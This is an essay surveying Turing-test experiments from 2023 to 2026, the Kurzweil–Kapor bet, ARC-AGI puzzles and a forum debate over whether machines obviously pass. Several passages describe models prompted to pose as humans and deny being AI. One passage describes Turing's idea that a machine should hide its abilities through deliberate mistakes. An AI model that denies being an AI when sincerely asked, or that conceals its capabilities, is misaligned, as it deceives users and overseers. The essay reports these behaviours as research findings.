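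Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can describe being in love or feeling the wind on one's face because people have written so much about both. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Their verdicts were more accurate when they based them on how a witness handled questions, or on something the witness did not know. One interrogator correctly chose a witness as the human because the witness did not know something "any AI should know".

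The online game of 2023 shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Players identified bots correctly 60 per cent of the time on average, but 65 per cent when they asked for something that AI systems usually refuse to do, and 68 per cent when they discussed geopolitical conflicts. Personal questions made almost no difference, because the bots had invented life stories to draw on. Players who mentioned spelling scored only 55 per cent. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players took a spelling mistake as proof of a human, when the bots had instructions to make mistakes.

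The results were similar in Finland. In 23 cases the judge cited colloquial language as a sign that a witness was human, but only 2 of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal history. They may also have done better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

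Here too, better interrogators may simply have chosen better questions. To find out, researchers would have to assign questions at random or train some interrogators and not others. In the 2026 experiments, for example, the students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the online participants did, but they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question.

Jones and Bergen found that neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably improved accuracy in either the fifteen-minute games or the shorter ones. But people sometimes misjudge their own knowledge, and using a chatbot every day is different from studying how chatbots fail.

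### How a machine can seem more human than a person

GPT-4.5 beat real people at seeming human, with a win rate of 73 per cent, so interrogators must have noticed a difference and misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators judge human-likeness indirectly, by comparing each witness with their own ideas of how people talk and how AI talks. A machine can beat a real person by sounding more like the interrogator's idea of a person or less like their idea of an AI. Many people know AI as a polite assistant that writes in full sentences and has an answer to everything. A bored teenager who types four words and admits to knowing nothing sounds very different from that, while a careful and helpful human witness may sound like a chatbot.

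The 2023 game supports this explanation. Players recognised people who used rude language as human 87 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for people in general. Rudeness also helped bots pass as human, since players identified vulgar bots only 52 per cent of the time. Players mistook very polite people for bots more often than average.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) later showed that the text still contained differences between the human and AI witnesses. The study gave AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games and asked them to pick the conversation in each pair that had the human witness. The original interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, was right in 78 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models,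 was right in 89 per cent when it saw only the witnesses' messages.

The persona prompt cut the human interrogators' accuracy from 69 to 40 per cent and Claude's from 96 to 59, but GPTZero did about as well with it as without it. The persona changed what people and language models notice in a conversation but left the statistical traces that GPTZero detects. GPTZero identified ELIZA only 59 per cent of the time, while Claude identified it every time. Claude may have had an unfair advantage, because it is newer than the models it was judging and its training data may have included their writing.

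When Jones and Bergen call a machine with a 50 per cent win rate "indistinguishable" from a human, they can only mean that these interrogators could not tell the two apart. That is all the Turing test requires, though the machine's conversations may still have differed from the humans'.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these two possibilities in an experiment with 3,824 people. People and models had answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Each participant read one human answer and one AI answer to the same question and had to say which was which. About half saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the rest saw answers from GPT-5. This was not a full Turing test, since nobody held a conversation or told the models to imitate a human.

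Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with a sensitivity score, where zero means a judge can't tell human and AI answers apart. When participants had to pick the human answer, their sensitivity fell from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors still separated GPT-5's answers from the human ones 93 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-5 also did well as a judge, with a sensitivity of about 2.

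People did worse with GPT-5 partly because they relied on an outdated clue. GPT-4 had written longer answers than people did, and participants treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, but participants kept using length and paid too little attention to punctuation and typing errors. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted better, but only when asked to pick the AI answer. If this also happens in Turing tests, a machine's score depends partly on how current the interrogators' idea of AI is, and the same model could do worse a few years later.

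The wording of the task also mattered. With GPT-5's answers, sensitivity was 0.77 when participants had to find the AI and 0.27 when they had to find the human, although identifying one answer identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their participants to find the human, which was the harder version in this experiment.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how often interrogators were right in the main conversational experiments. Someone guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. By December 2026, all the models in the table had successors.

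| Experiment | Model and release date | Format | Length of game | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | GPT-4 and others (2023) | Two-party, online | 2 minutes | 60% (games with bots) |
| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 (March 2023) | Three-party, WhatsApp | 7 minutes | 90% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Three-party, in person | No limit | 97% |
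| Rahimov and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, told to act human (September 2024) | Three-party, online | 5 minutes | 71% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 with a persona (July 2024) | Three-party, online | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona (February 2025) | Three-party, online | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 with a persona (July 2024) | Three-party, online | 15 minutes | 44% |
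| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona (August 2025) | Three-party, online | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with a persona (December 2025) | Three-party, online | 30 to 100 minutes | 47% (8% undecided) |

A good model and a good prompt both seem to matter. Interrogators appear to have caught the 2023 models and a very small 2024 model, while larger and newer models passed as human. But every machine that passed also had a persona prompt, and GPT-4.5 without one lost nearly two thirds of its games. With a persona, even the older GPT-4 did fairly well in the two-party test that Jones and Bergen ran with 500 participants, where interrogators judged it to be human about half the time.

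Researchers have isolated the prompt better than any other factor. Jones and Bergen tested the same models with the same interrogators, with and without a persona, and Rahimov and colleagues found an effect in both of their settings. Nobody in these studies has identified which part of a persona produces the effect. It could be the slang, the short replies, the claimed ignorance or the lack of effort to persuade.

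The 2026 experiments also partly isolated the effect of the model, since GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa with the same persona under the same conditions. They do not show how much of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo comes from the model, because nobody has given the two the same prompt in the same test. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. If it would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's by as much, it accounts for about half the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's 3 per cent and GPT-4.5's 73. This is a rough guess, because a weaker model might gain less.

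There is less evidence on the effect of conversation length. LLaMa is the only model tested with the same persona in both five- and fifteen-minute games. Its score with online participants was lower in the longer games, but that could be chance, and the participants were different people. More text does not always help people tell humans from AI. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that people who compared human and AI-written group discussions picked the human one 61 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance with the longest threads. None of these studies compared short games with continuous conversations of an hour or more.

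Researchers have hardly begun to separate the effects of different parts of the test setting. Rahimov and colleagues changed the format, the time limit, the bonus and the quiz together, so any of them could have produced the improvement. They criticise Jones and Bergen for offering no bonus and note that about a quarter of interrogators failed to identify even ELIZA. Stronger incentives might well have lowered ELIZA's score, but it is less clear that they would have lowered GPT-4.5's, because interrogators who try harder with the wrong idea of AI may only make the same mistakes more consistently. None of these experiments compared games played in person with the same games played online.

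Judges' accuracy may also depend on whether the conversation is typed or spoken. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people judging spoken dialogues were right 73 per cent of the time overall, and 84 per cent when one speaker was a machine. Speech gives a judge extra clues, such as tone and timing, though Turing deliberately excluded the voice from his test.

Nobody can tell whether the student judges did better because they were sharper or because their witnesses were fellow students. Jones and Bergen also adjusted the prompts to suit each group. None of these live experiments compared expert judges with ordinary people.

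The most useful next experiment would be to test one model with both the Canterbury prompt and the 19-year-old persona, each in person without a time limit and online for five minutes. GPT-4.5 is no longer available for this, but anyone can download Meta's LLaMa-3.1.

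## The unrestricted test and whether a machine could pass it today

None of the experiments described so far let skilled judges ask anything they liked for hours. Daniel Dennett thought weaker versions proved very little. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he called the unrestricted test "the only test that is of any theoretical interest at all".

### Dennett's case for a test without limits

Dennett's reason was that conversation can probe any competence. A judge who may ask anything can ask the witness to explain a joke, plan a dinner for a guest with allergies or find the flaw in an argument. A good answer usually takes some grasp of the subject, and the developer can't know which subjects will come up. A machine that does well for a few hours on whatever subjects the judge chooses would therefore probably do well on others too. Dennett thought people underestimated the test because they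 forgot that judges could ask "off-the-wall questions".

This reasoning works only if the developer can't prepare for the questions. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), an early online summary of the essay, recommends Dennett's comparison with a test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on any given day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test is a good shortcut because a city with all of these nearly always has much else to offer. A small town could cheat by hiring musicians, athletes and a chef and renting a painting, but only because it knows the list.

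A Turing test with fixed topics gives the developer such a list. Dennett warned that "cheapened versions" of the test were everywhere. Because people routinely judge one another's intelligence from casual conversation, he feared that they would judge computers the same way and credit them with too much understanding. A program that copes with one topic for five minutes has shown only that it can cope with that topic, but people who hear that it has passed the Turing test may assume that it can cope with others.

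An unrestricted test needs judges who know what to ask. Lifting the limits achieves little if they stick to small talk, as many did in the five-minute games. Salon (2003) quotes a remedy Dennett once proposed for the Loebner contest, in which programs would first have to complete compulsory exercises, like the "school figures" of competitive ice skating. The exercises included working out what a pronoun refers to and following an argument with an unstated premise. Only programs that did well would reach the final.

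When the essay was reissued in 2004, Dennett added that people misjudge the test "by orders of magnitude" and that no computer was likely ever to pass it. He did not specify what would count as a pass. In a later essay, *Turing's Brainchild*, he compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went in. But a test with no time limit and no fixed panel of judges does not give such a clear result, because anyone who doubts the outcome can ask for another hour of questions.

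### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The best-known attempt to turn the idea into a contest with a definite result is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says yes and Kapor says no, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

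1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people acting for them, take two of the seats and choose the third member together.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human rivals for the computer, known as foils. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total.
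4. All the candidates try to seem as human as possible, and all of them may invent their life stories.
5. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.

The computer wins a trial if at least two of the three judges take it for a human and its median rank (the middle of the three ranks it receives) is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. A session includes at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer has to win.

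Two hours per witness is far longer than the fifteen minutes interrogators had for two witnesses in Jones and Bergen's longest games. In other respects the rules are less demanding than they look, since they don't require expert judges. They also define a human as someone whose intelligence hasn't been enhanced by a machine, even an external computer, so a judge presumably couldn't run the conversations through a detector like GPTZero.

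With only three judges, luck also affects the result. A machine that 30 per cent of judges would take for human would still fool at least two of the three in about 22 per cent of trials (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). The ranking condition and the repeated trials make a lucky pass less likely, but how much less depends on how the committee combines the results.

Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about what a machine can learn from text. Kapor could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. But he argued that people learn mostly from experience, and that a clever judge would ask about bodies, senses and emotions, where what people know is largely tacit and so nobody has written it down. Kurzweil replied that people jump between subjects so freely that a conversation can quickly touch on all human knowledge, and that no simple set of tricks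 would get a machine through a well-designed test.

The evidence since then is mixed, but Kapor's argument is much weaker than it was. Questions about human experiences did little to help judges identify the machines in the five-minute games, so people may have written down more of this knowledge than he supposed. A test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite, fits his argument better. The model could reproduce the facts and slang of climbing but could not talk convincingly about its physical side. Judges may therefore need to share a particular kind of experience with the human witness for tacit knowledge to help them much.

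The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Kurzweil has not tried to claim an easy win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he rejected Eugene Goostman's supposed pass, posted a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus whether a machine would pass under the bet's rules before 2030. In 2025, they put the chance at 85 per cent. Traders on a similar site, Manifold, gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance in the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

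A separate question on Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), concerns a test in which knowledgeable judges try to expose the machine. The forecast in 2025 was May 2029. All of these estimates predate the best models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what those models could do.

### Puzzles that people can solve and machines cannot

In a forum exchange in October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued that language models would certainly fail a rigorous test, because a judge could give them puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark maintained by ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Bouchard reasoned that people solve nearly all of these puzzles while the best AI systems solved under 30 per cent, so a judge could use them to tell the two apart.

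Turing's paper does not rule this out, and his sample questions include a chess problem and a sum. The text-only format is not much of an obstacle either, because a patient judge could type out a grid square by square.

The claim about people needs qualification. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could therefore have been included. An ordinary human witness would get some puzzles wrong, so a judge would have to set several and compare the scores. Even so, Bouchard was probably right about the models of the time.

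The argument did not hold for long. The best commercial model had reached 37.6 per cent by December 2025, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 per cent, with the best models from Google and Anthropic less than three points behind.

Bouchard had called the puzzles just an easy example, and a judge could soon have found a replacement. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games that the player has to figure out without instructions. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using software adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored lower with the standard software, but a team trying to pass a Turing test would use whatever worked best.

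Judges can fairly keep replacing the task, because the rules have always let them ask for anything a person can do. New puzzles are also useful because a high score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is stronger evidence of general ability than a high score on a familiar one. Developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-2, much as the people of the town in Dennett's example knew the list of criteria for a great city.

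However, the unrestricted test can refute a claim that a machine has passed but not confirm one, unless someone fixes the number of judges and hours in advance, as Kurzweil and Kapor did. A machine fails as soon as a judge finds something that people can do and it cannot. If no judge finds anything, a sceptic can always say that the judges did not look hard enough.

In October 2025, Bouchard could name a task, cite the scores and show that a machine would fail. Anyone who says the same of today's models needs a current example, and it has to be something that ordinary people can do in a text conversation. Without an example, the claim that such a task must exist is a guess, though it may be true.

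### Three months as a remote worker

Bouchard also suggested a harder version, in which an AI system replaces an office worker who deals with colleagues only through email and chat, and has to pass for a person for about three months. This is better than an endless supply of puzzles because the test's length and the machine's task are set in advance. It also tests abilities that a two-hour interview barely covers, such as keeping promises made weeks earlier and learning how a particular office works.

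The nearest thing to a measurement is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

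On these figures, the best agent still fell short of a professional in nearly six projects out of ten. An employee with that record would attract attention, although colleagues might suspect incompetence before they suspected a machine. The score is also hard to apply to a single job, because the projects come from many trades and a human specialist in one would do badly in most of the others. An AI system with a mediocre overall score could still be good enough for one job.

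The index doesn't require agents to pass as human or get along with colleagues. A machine could do the work well and still give itself away, for example by answering at four in the morning every day. Progress on the index therefore removes one obstacle to passing Bouchard's test, but it doesn't show that a machine would pass.

Much would depend on what the colleagues know. An interrogator in a Turing test is looking for a machine, while most office workers have no reason to suspect one. If nobody warned the colleagues, three months at work could be easier to pass than two hours with a determined judge.

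In *The Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined another long test, in which a program keeps up email friendships with 100 people, using a different name and identity with each. A committee studies the correspondence for several months before declaring the program the winner. The pen pals learn only afterwards that they took part. The program has to keep 100 invented lives consistent, but it never has to deliver any work, so Harnad's test and Bouchard's could easily give different results for the same machine.

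### What could give a machine away now

None of the experiments described earlier used the leading models of late 2026, so nobody can say with confidence whether one of them would pass an unrestricted test. A pass under the rules of the bet looks plausible. GPT-5 had already done better than the human witnesses in fifteen-minute games, and the puzzles that would have exposed a model in 2025 no longer do. But judges who study language models for a living would be much harder to fool than the participants in those games. They would know which tricks make a model drop its role, and over two hours they could return to earlier answers to check for contradictions.

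Such judges could also catch a machine by finding something it does too well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the games' levels. In the spring of 2026, a judge who used these games would have recognised a machine because it could hardly play. Later that year, a machine might have failed the same test because it played better than people do.

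A machine can also give itself away by knowing too much. Few people can discuss medieval law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar equally well, and fewer still can do so without pausing. In 2002, Kurzweil predicted that a computer with human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it", because it would keep computers' existing advantages in speed and memory. If he is right, the period in which a machine performs at a human level without holding back may be very short.

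Turing's answer to this problem was that the machine would deliberately make arithmetical mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". On this view, hiding an ability is part of playing the game well.

This answer is good but incomplete. Being too capable is usually easier to correct than lacking an ability, because the machine only has to hide what it can do. Jones and Bergen's software already delayed the replies, and their persona kept them short. Over several hours, however, hiding an ability becomes difficult. The machine has to make the mistakes that a person of a certain age and education would make, about as often as that person would, and take as long to reply. It also has to be consistent, so a witness who struggles with percentages at ten o'clock should not solve an equation at eleven.

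In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) offer a way to study imitation without humans. One AI system tries to pass as another, and a second copy of the imitated system acts as the judge. Their example of a failure unrelated to intelligence is a system whose copies all know a secret password and ask for it. An outsider will fail, however capable it is, unless it can talk to a copy beforehand and learn the password. Some questions that expose a machine in the ordinary test may be similar, such as one about a joke known only to students at one university.

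Mitropolsky and colleagues played the game with nine language models and found that the ranking broadly matched the one from standard benchmarks, which suggests that ability still usually helps. The AI judges also asked about science, mathematics and logic more often than human interrogators do. This makes the test harder as the judges improve, which is what Dennett wanted from an unrestricted test. But imitating other models differs from imitating people, and a model that has to seem less capable than it is may face a different problem.

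The simplest way to catch a machine is to ask whether it is one. Companies generally train their commercial models not to deny being AI when a user sincerely asks, so a model may fail the test because of its developer's rule. Temtsin and colleagues had to account for this when they chose a chatbot, and they prompted GPT-4 Turbo to deny being a robot in a single sentence.

Some interrogators in the five-minute games asked directly whether the witness was human. A model that answered honestly would have lost nearly all of those games, however well it handled the other questions. A developer could argue that a model does no harm by claiming to be human in a game where everyone has agreed to be deceived. The models in the main experiments pretended to be human when told to, and the rules of the bet allow every candidate to lie.

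## The claim that the test is obviously passed

Many chatbot users think machines can obviously pass any sensible version of the Turing test, so they see no need for longer games or tougher judges. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for this view in October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose members often debate the risks of AI. He was debating Yarrow Bouchard, who proposed the puzzle questions and the three months of remote work in the same discussion.

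### The exchange between Byrnes and Bouchard

Bouchard and Byrnes were at first arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bouchard had written a post claiming that AGI was extremely unlikely by 2032. Even if researchers soon found a better approach than language models, he thought, they were very unlikely to turn it into AGI within seven years. Byrnes answered that a lot can happen in seven years. In 2018, language models were the subject of a few obscure papers. By 2025 they could pass PhD qualifying exams, and in his view they had so clearly surpassed the Turing test that people had stopped talking about it.

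Bouchard replied that no machine had passed a rigorous version. Byrnes conceded that the test was a distraction from their main argument, but he stood by his claim. Written out in full, his reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A version of the Turing test is reasonable if it matches what Turing, or someone in 2010, might have had in mind. It is not reasonable if somebody designed it after learning what language models are bad at.
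2. A researcher could pass any reasonable version today "with at most a modest amount of work and money".
3. This is obvious to everyone.
4. If the answer to a question is obvious to everyone, nobody should spend time on it.
5. Therefore, nobody should spend time on whether a machine can pass the Turing test.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it sounds. Byrnes was describing what a researcher could do, not reporting that anyone had done it. He also doesn't think passing the test would show that a machine is AGI, or that language models will ever become AGI. Bouchard doesn't think they are a path to AGI either.

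### What modest work and money can buy

Byrnes was right about the effort needed to pass the five-minute game. Jones and Bergen needed only a good prompt, but the choice of prompt mattered. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that performance "dropped sharply" without the persona.

Byrnes's claim is a prediction when applied to a test that lasts hours and uses skilled judges. No model has passed such a test, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because hardly anyone has tried. Members of the website LessWrong discussed why in a 2024 thread, *Why isn't there yet a paper in Nature or Science*. One thought AI companies had good reason not to try, because a model that imitates people perfectly would cost a great deal, could not be sold as a product and might become a public relations disaster. Another blamed the training that turns a language model into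 a helpful assistant, because it leaves the model with a recognisable style, and suggested using a model without this training and telling it that the text was a transcript of two humans talking. If this worked, it would be a cheap way to pass, which would support Byrnes's claim.

Bouchard predicted the opposite, that no language model could get through hours of questioning by competent judges, "even with a lot of resources". Neither of them could point to a serious attempt.

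### What people meant by the test in 2010

A 2010 cut-off is a sensible way to stop people from tailoring the test to exclude certain machines. It also makes the claim easier to check, because several people had written down rules for the test by then.

Turing's forecast was the easiest standard to meet, and machines have now met it. The Loebner Prize had a stricter one. IOL's *UK university holds AI test*, a news report on the 2008 contest, says that to win the silver medal, a program had to pass a longer version of the test and fool at least half the judges. One entrant, Elbot, joked about pouring milk instead of oil over its breakfast. Its developer explained that Elbot tried to dominate the conversation to keep it away from subjects the program couldn't handle.

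Tricks like this made researchers wary of short tests. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey that asked people at a 2009 AGI conference when machines would reach various milestones, including passing the Turing test. Some participants asked which version of the test was meant. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the researchers told them to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, because a chatbot might game the shorter version. One expert expected Nobel-quality research to be easier for a machine than the Turing test, since a machine in the test would also have to hide its mental superiority. Participants may not all have had the same test in mind, but some clearly imagined a very hard one.

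In 2002, Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a test with two hours per witness. Nobody has run their test yet or reported a pass in a continuous one-hour conversation with informed judges. Byrnes could be right that a machine would pass both, but the five-minute results don't prove that it would pass "any" reasonable version. He would have to show either that the longer tests are unreasonable or that machines can pass them.

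His appeal to what Turing had in mind is also inconclusive. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing told radio listeners in 1952 that the questions "don't really have to be questions", and compared them to questions in a law court. The comparison suggests an exchange closer to cross-examination than to small talk.

Another problem with the 2010 cut-off is that it fixes only the rules, not the questions. Byrnes wanted to exclude tests that exploit the known weaknesses of language models, but the older rules mostly let the judge choose what to ask. A judge following rules from 2002 in a 2025 test could use anything people had learned about language models in between. Byrnes's best reply is that Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines, and such people might not know what to ask. But Dennett had been calling for unrestricted, off-the-wall questions since 1985, so his version of the test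 also predates the cut-off.

### Obvious to whom?

Bouchard's disagreement shows that the answer was not obvious to everyone. The LessWrong discussion the year before was also divided. The person who started it thought that "we're kind of past that", while another participant wrote that language models "haven't passed it and aren't close".

Byrnes may only have meant that most people who follow AI would agree with him, but people who follow AI have found contradictory things obvious. The LessWrong participant who said models weren't close also claimed that none could fool a judge who made a little effort, even one who knew nothing about language models, and expected the next generation to fail too. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 then did better than the human witnesses in Jones and Bergen's games. The participant could still object that the interrogators weren't trying hard enough.

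Someone else reanalysed the data from the five-minute games and found that people began to beat the best model once interrogators had received seven or eight replies. This commenter wrote that it had been "already obvious" that the time limit was the main cause of the result. But in the fifteen-minute games, which allowed more replies than that, interrogators still chose GPT-5 over the human more than half the time. More time may help interrogators, but it didn't help them as much as this analysis suggested.

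In a standard philosophical example of disagreement between equally informed people, two friends work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets £43 while the other gets £45. Many philosophers think both should become less confident until they have checked. Others think the one who added correctly may remain confident, since the other's mistake doesn't make that calculation less sound. On either view, neither friend can say that the answer is obvious to everyone at the table. It's also possible that both added correctly but only one included the tip.

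### When everyday experience is enough

Byrnes's impatience is easier to defend than his claim about "everyone". People can know some things without an experiment, and sometimes they learn more by looking directly than by running one.

In *Proof of an External World*, the philosopher G. E. Moore defended this attitude. To prove that things exist outside our minds, he held up his hands and said "Here is one hand" and "here is another". He insisted that this was a rigorous proof because the premise was different from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true and didn't merely believe it, and the conclusion followed from it. He compared it to settling an argument about whether a page contains three misprints by pointing to them.

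Everyday experience is most useful for testing claims that something never happens, when anyone would notice if it did. If someone says that no machine can hold a fluent conversation about an unfamiliar subject, anyone with a chatbot can refute them in a minute. A study with hundreds of participants would add nothing, because one clear example is enough and both parties can see it.

Moore also thought that people can know things they cannot prove. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody can know for certain that an object in front of them is a pencil. Moore replied that this argument rested on four assumptions, and that he was more certain that he knew the object was a pencil than of any of them. The lecture notes *Moore's "A Defence of Common Sense"* call this the "Moore shift". When an argument implies that we don't know something obvious, Moore concludes that one of its premises is false.

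A defender of Byrnes could argue in the same way that if a strict definition implies that today's chatbots fail the Turing test, we should reject the definition. This would be persuasive if everybody were as sure that chatbots pass as Moore's audience was that he had hands. But Bouchard had seen the same chatbots as Byrnes and reached a different conclusion.

Common sense is also a less reliable guide when the facts change quickly. The philosopher William Lycan quotes the objection that treating common-sense beliefs as justified until someone refutes them favours defenders of the status quo. Unlike beliefs about hands, which have long been stable, beliefs about what machines can do have changed. Byrnes imagined telling someone in 2018 what language models would do by 2025, and supposed that the listener would find it absurd. If so, a strong feeling about what AI obviously can or can't do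 may be out of date within a few years.

### What using a chatbot does not show

The comparison between chatbots and Moore's proof fails because the proof required Moore to know his premise. A person who opens a chatbot already knows that it is a machine. They can observe that it writes well, but they can't observe themselves failing to tell it from a human, because they never had to try and have no human witness to compare it with.

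A chatbot can sound very human and still fail to pass as a person in the test. One forum commenter recalled being shocked by how human GPT-4.5 seemed and no longer having to "mentally squint" when talking to it. Yet without a persona prompt, the same model lost most of its games against real people. The commenter's impression may have been accurate as a comparison with earlier chatbots, but it was a poor guide to the test result.

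Rapaport describes two ways of judging a machine, using Dennett's terms. In a "friendly conversation", an ordinary person chats with the machine and treats it as intelligent unless something goes badly wrong. In "aggressive probing", an expert looks for failures. Most everyday use is friendly conversation. Rapaport argues that someone who accepts an AI-generated answer at the top of a Google search has already judged it, perhaps without realising, to be as good as a knowledgeable person's. That judgment may be sensible for the purpose, but the person searching isn't trying to find out whether the answer came from a human.

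Friendly conversation is also where the ELIZA effect is strongest. Rapaport recalls a session in which someone talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Near the end, the program repeated an earlier comment, and the combination happened to suggest a new reading of the play. "How interesting!" the user replied. "I never thought of that!" The insight came from the user, since ELIZA was only matching patterns.

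LessWrong members disagreed about what such episodes show. One suggested that ELIZA had passed a Turing test with non-expert judges long before language models existed. Another replied that ELIZA's users may have acted as if it were human but didn't believe it was, and would have exposed it at once if they had tried. The reply is probably closer to the truth, although about a quarter of the interrogators who met ELIZA in the five-minute games judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human.

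People can also meet a machine without knowing it, on social media for example. This is more like a real test, but readers often can't question the writer. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (2024) examined this situation by giving people transcripts of other people's conversations. These readers were less accurate than the original interrogators, and judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did real people.

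People also have no reliable record of their mistakes outside the laboratory. Someone who mistakes a bot for a person usually never finds out, but remembers the bots they recognized. Everyday experience can therefore leave people both too impressed by fluent machines and too confident that they would always spot one.

### Moving the goalposts

Byrnes accused people of "moving the goalposts" when they design tests around the weaknesses of language models. Moving the goalposts means changing the conditions for success once a machine is about to meet them, and the AI effect makes this a real danger. Someone who would have accepted a five-minute test in 2010 but now demands two hours has done this. They may have a good reason, but they should admit that they have changed their mind.

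Changes to the test have also favoured the machines. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the first Loebner contest in 1991, explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the organisers limited the topic and tenor of the conversations to give the computers "a fighting chance". A chatbot enthusiast complained in 2013, however, that the organisers had since made the contest harder whenever a program came close.

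Bouchard replied to Byrnes that people asked computers easier questions when they expected less of them, and should be free to ask harder ones as computers improve. This is fair if the aim is to find out what a machine can do, although changing the rules of a prize competition after a competitor has met them would be a kind of cheating. Bouchard's demand for an unrestricted test also came from Dennett's 1985 essay, so it was not a new standard.

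The choice of questions matters so much because language models are good at some things and strangely bad at others. One LessWrong participant pointed out that Turing expected the first intelligent machine to have roughly human abilities in every area, in which case the judge's questions would make little difference. When a machine's abilities are uneven, a judge who talks about films may be fooled while a judge who sets a puzzle is not, and both can think their questions were reasonable.

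Harder questions become a problem when no answer could change the critic's mind. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes simple tasks that language models failed and argues that these failures are strong evidence that the models won't become AGI without new breakthroughs. The essay also says in advance that later success on the same tasks "will provide zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, because AI companies might fix those particular failures after reading about them.

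This is more honest than changing the standard afterwards, and it has some logic, since developers can prepare for a published list of tasks. But "zero" is probably too strong, since a model may also succeed because it has become better at reasoning. A critic who discounts success on one set of tasks should name another result that would count. Bouchard partly did this by listing several areas where AI was weak and agreeing that major improvement in them would be a reason to expect AGI sooner.

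### Is the dispute only about words?

After Bouchard brought up the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Byrnes agreed that they could distinguish a person from a 2025 language model. He called the question of whether the model therefore failed the Turing test "a pointless argument over definitions" and offered Bouchard the last word.

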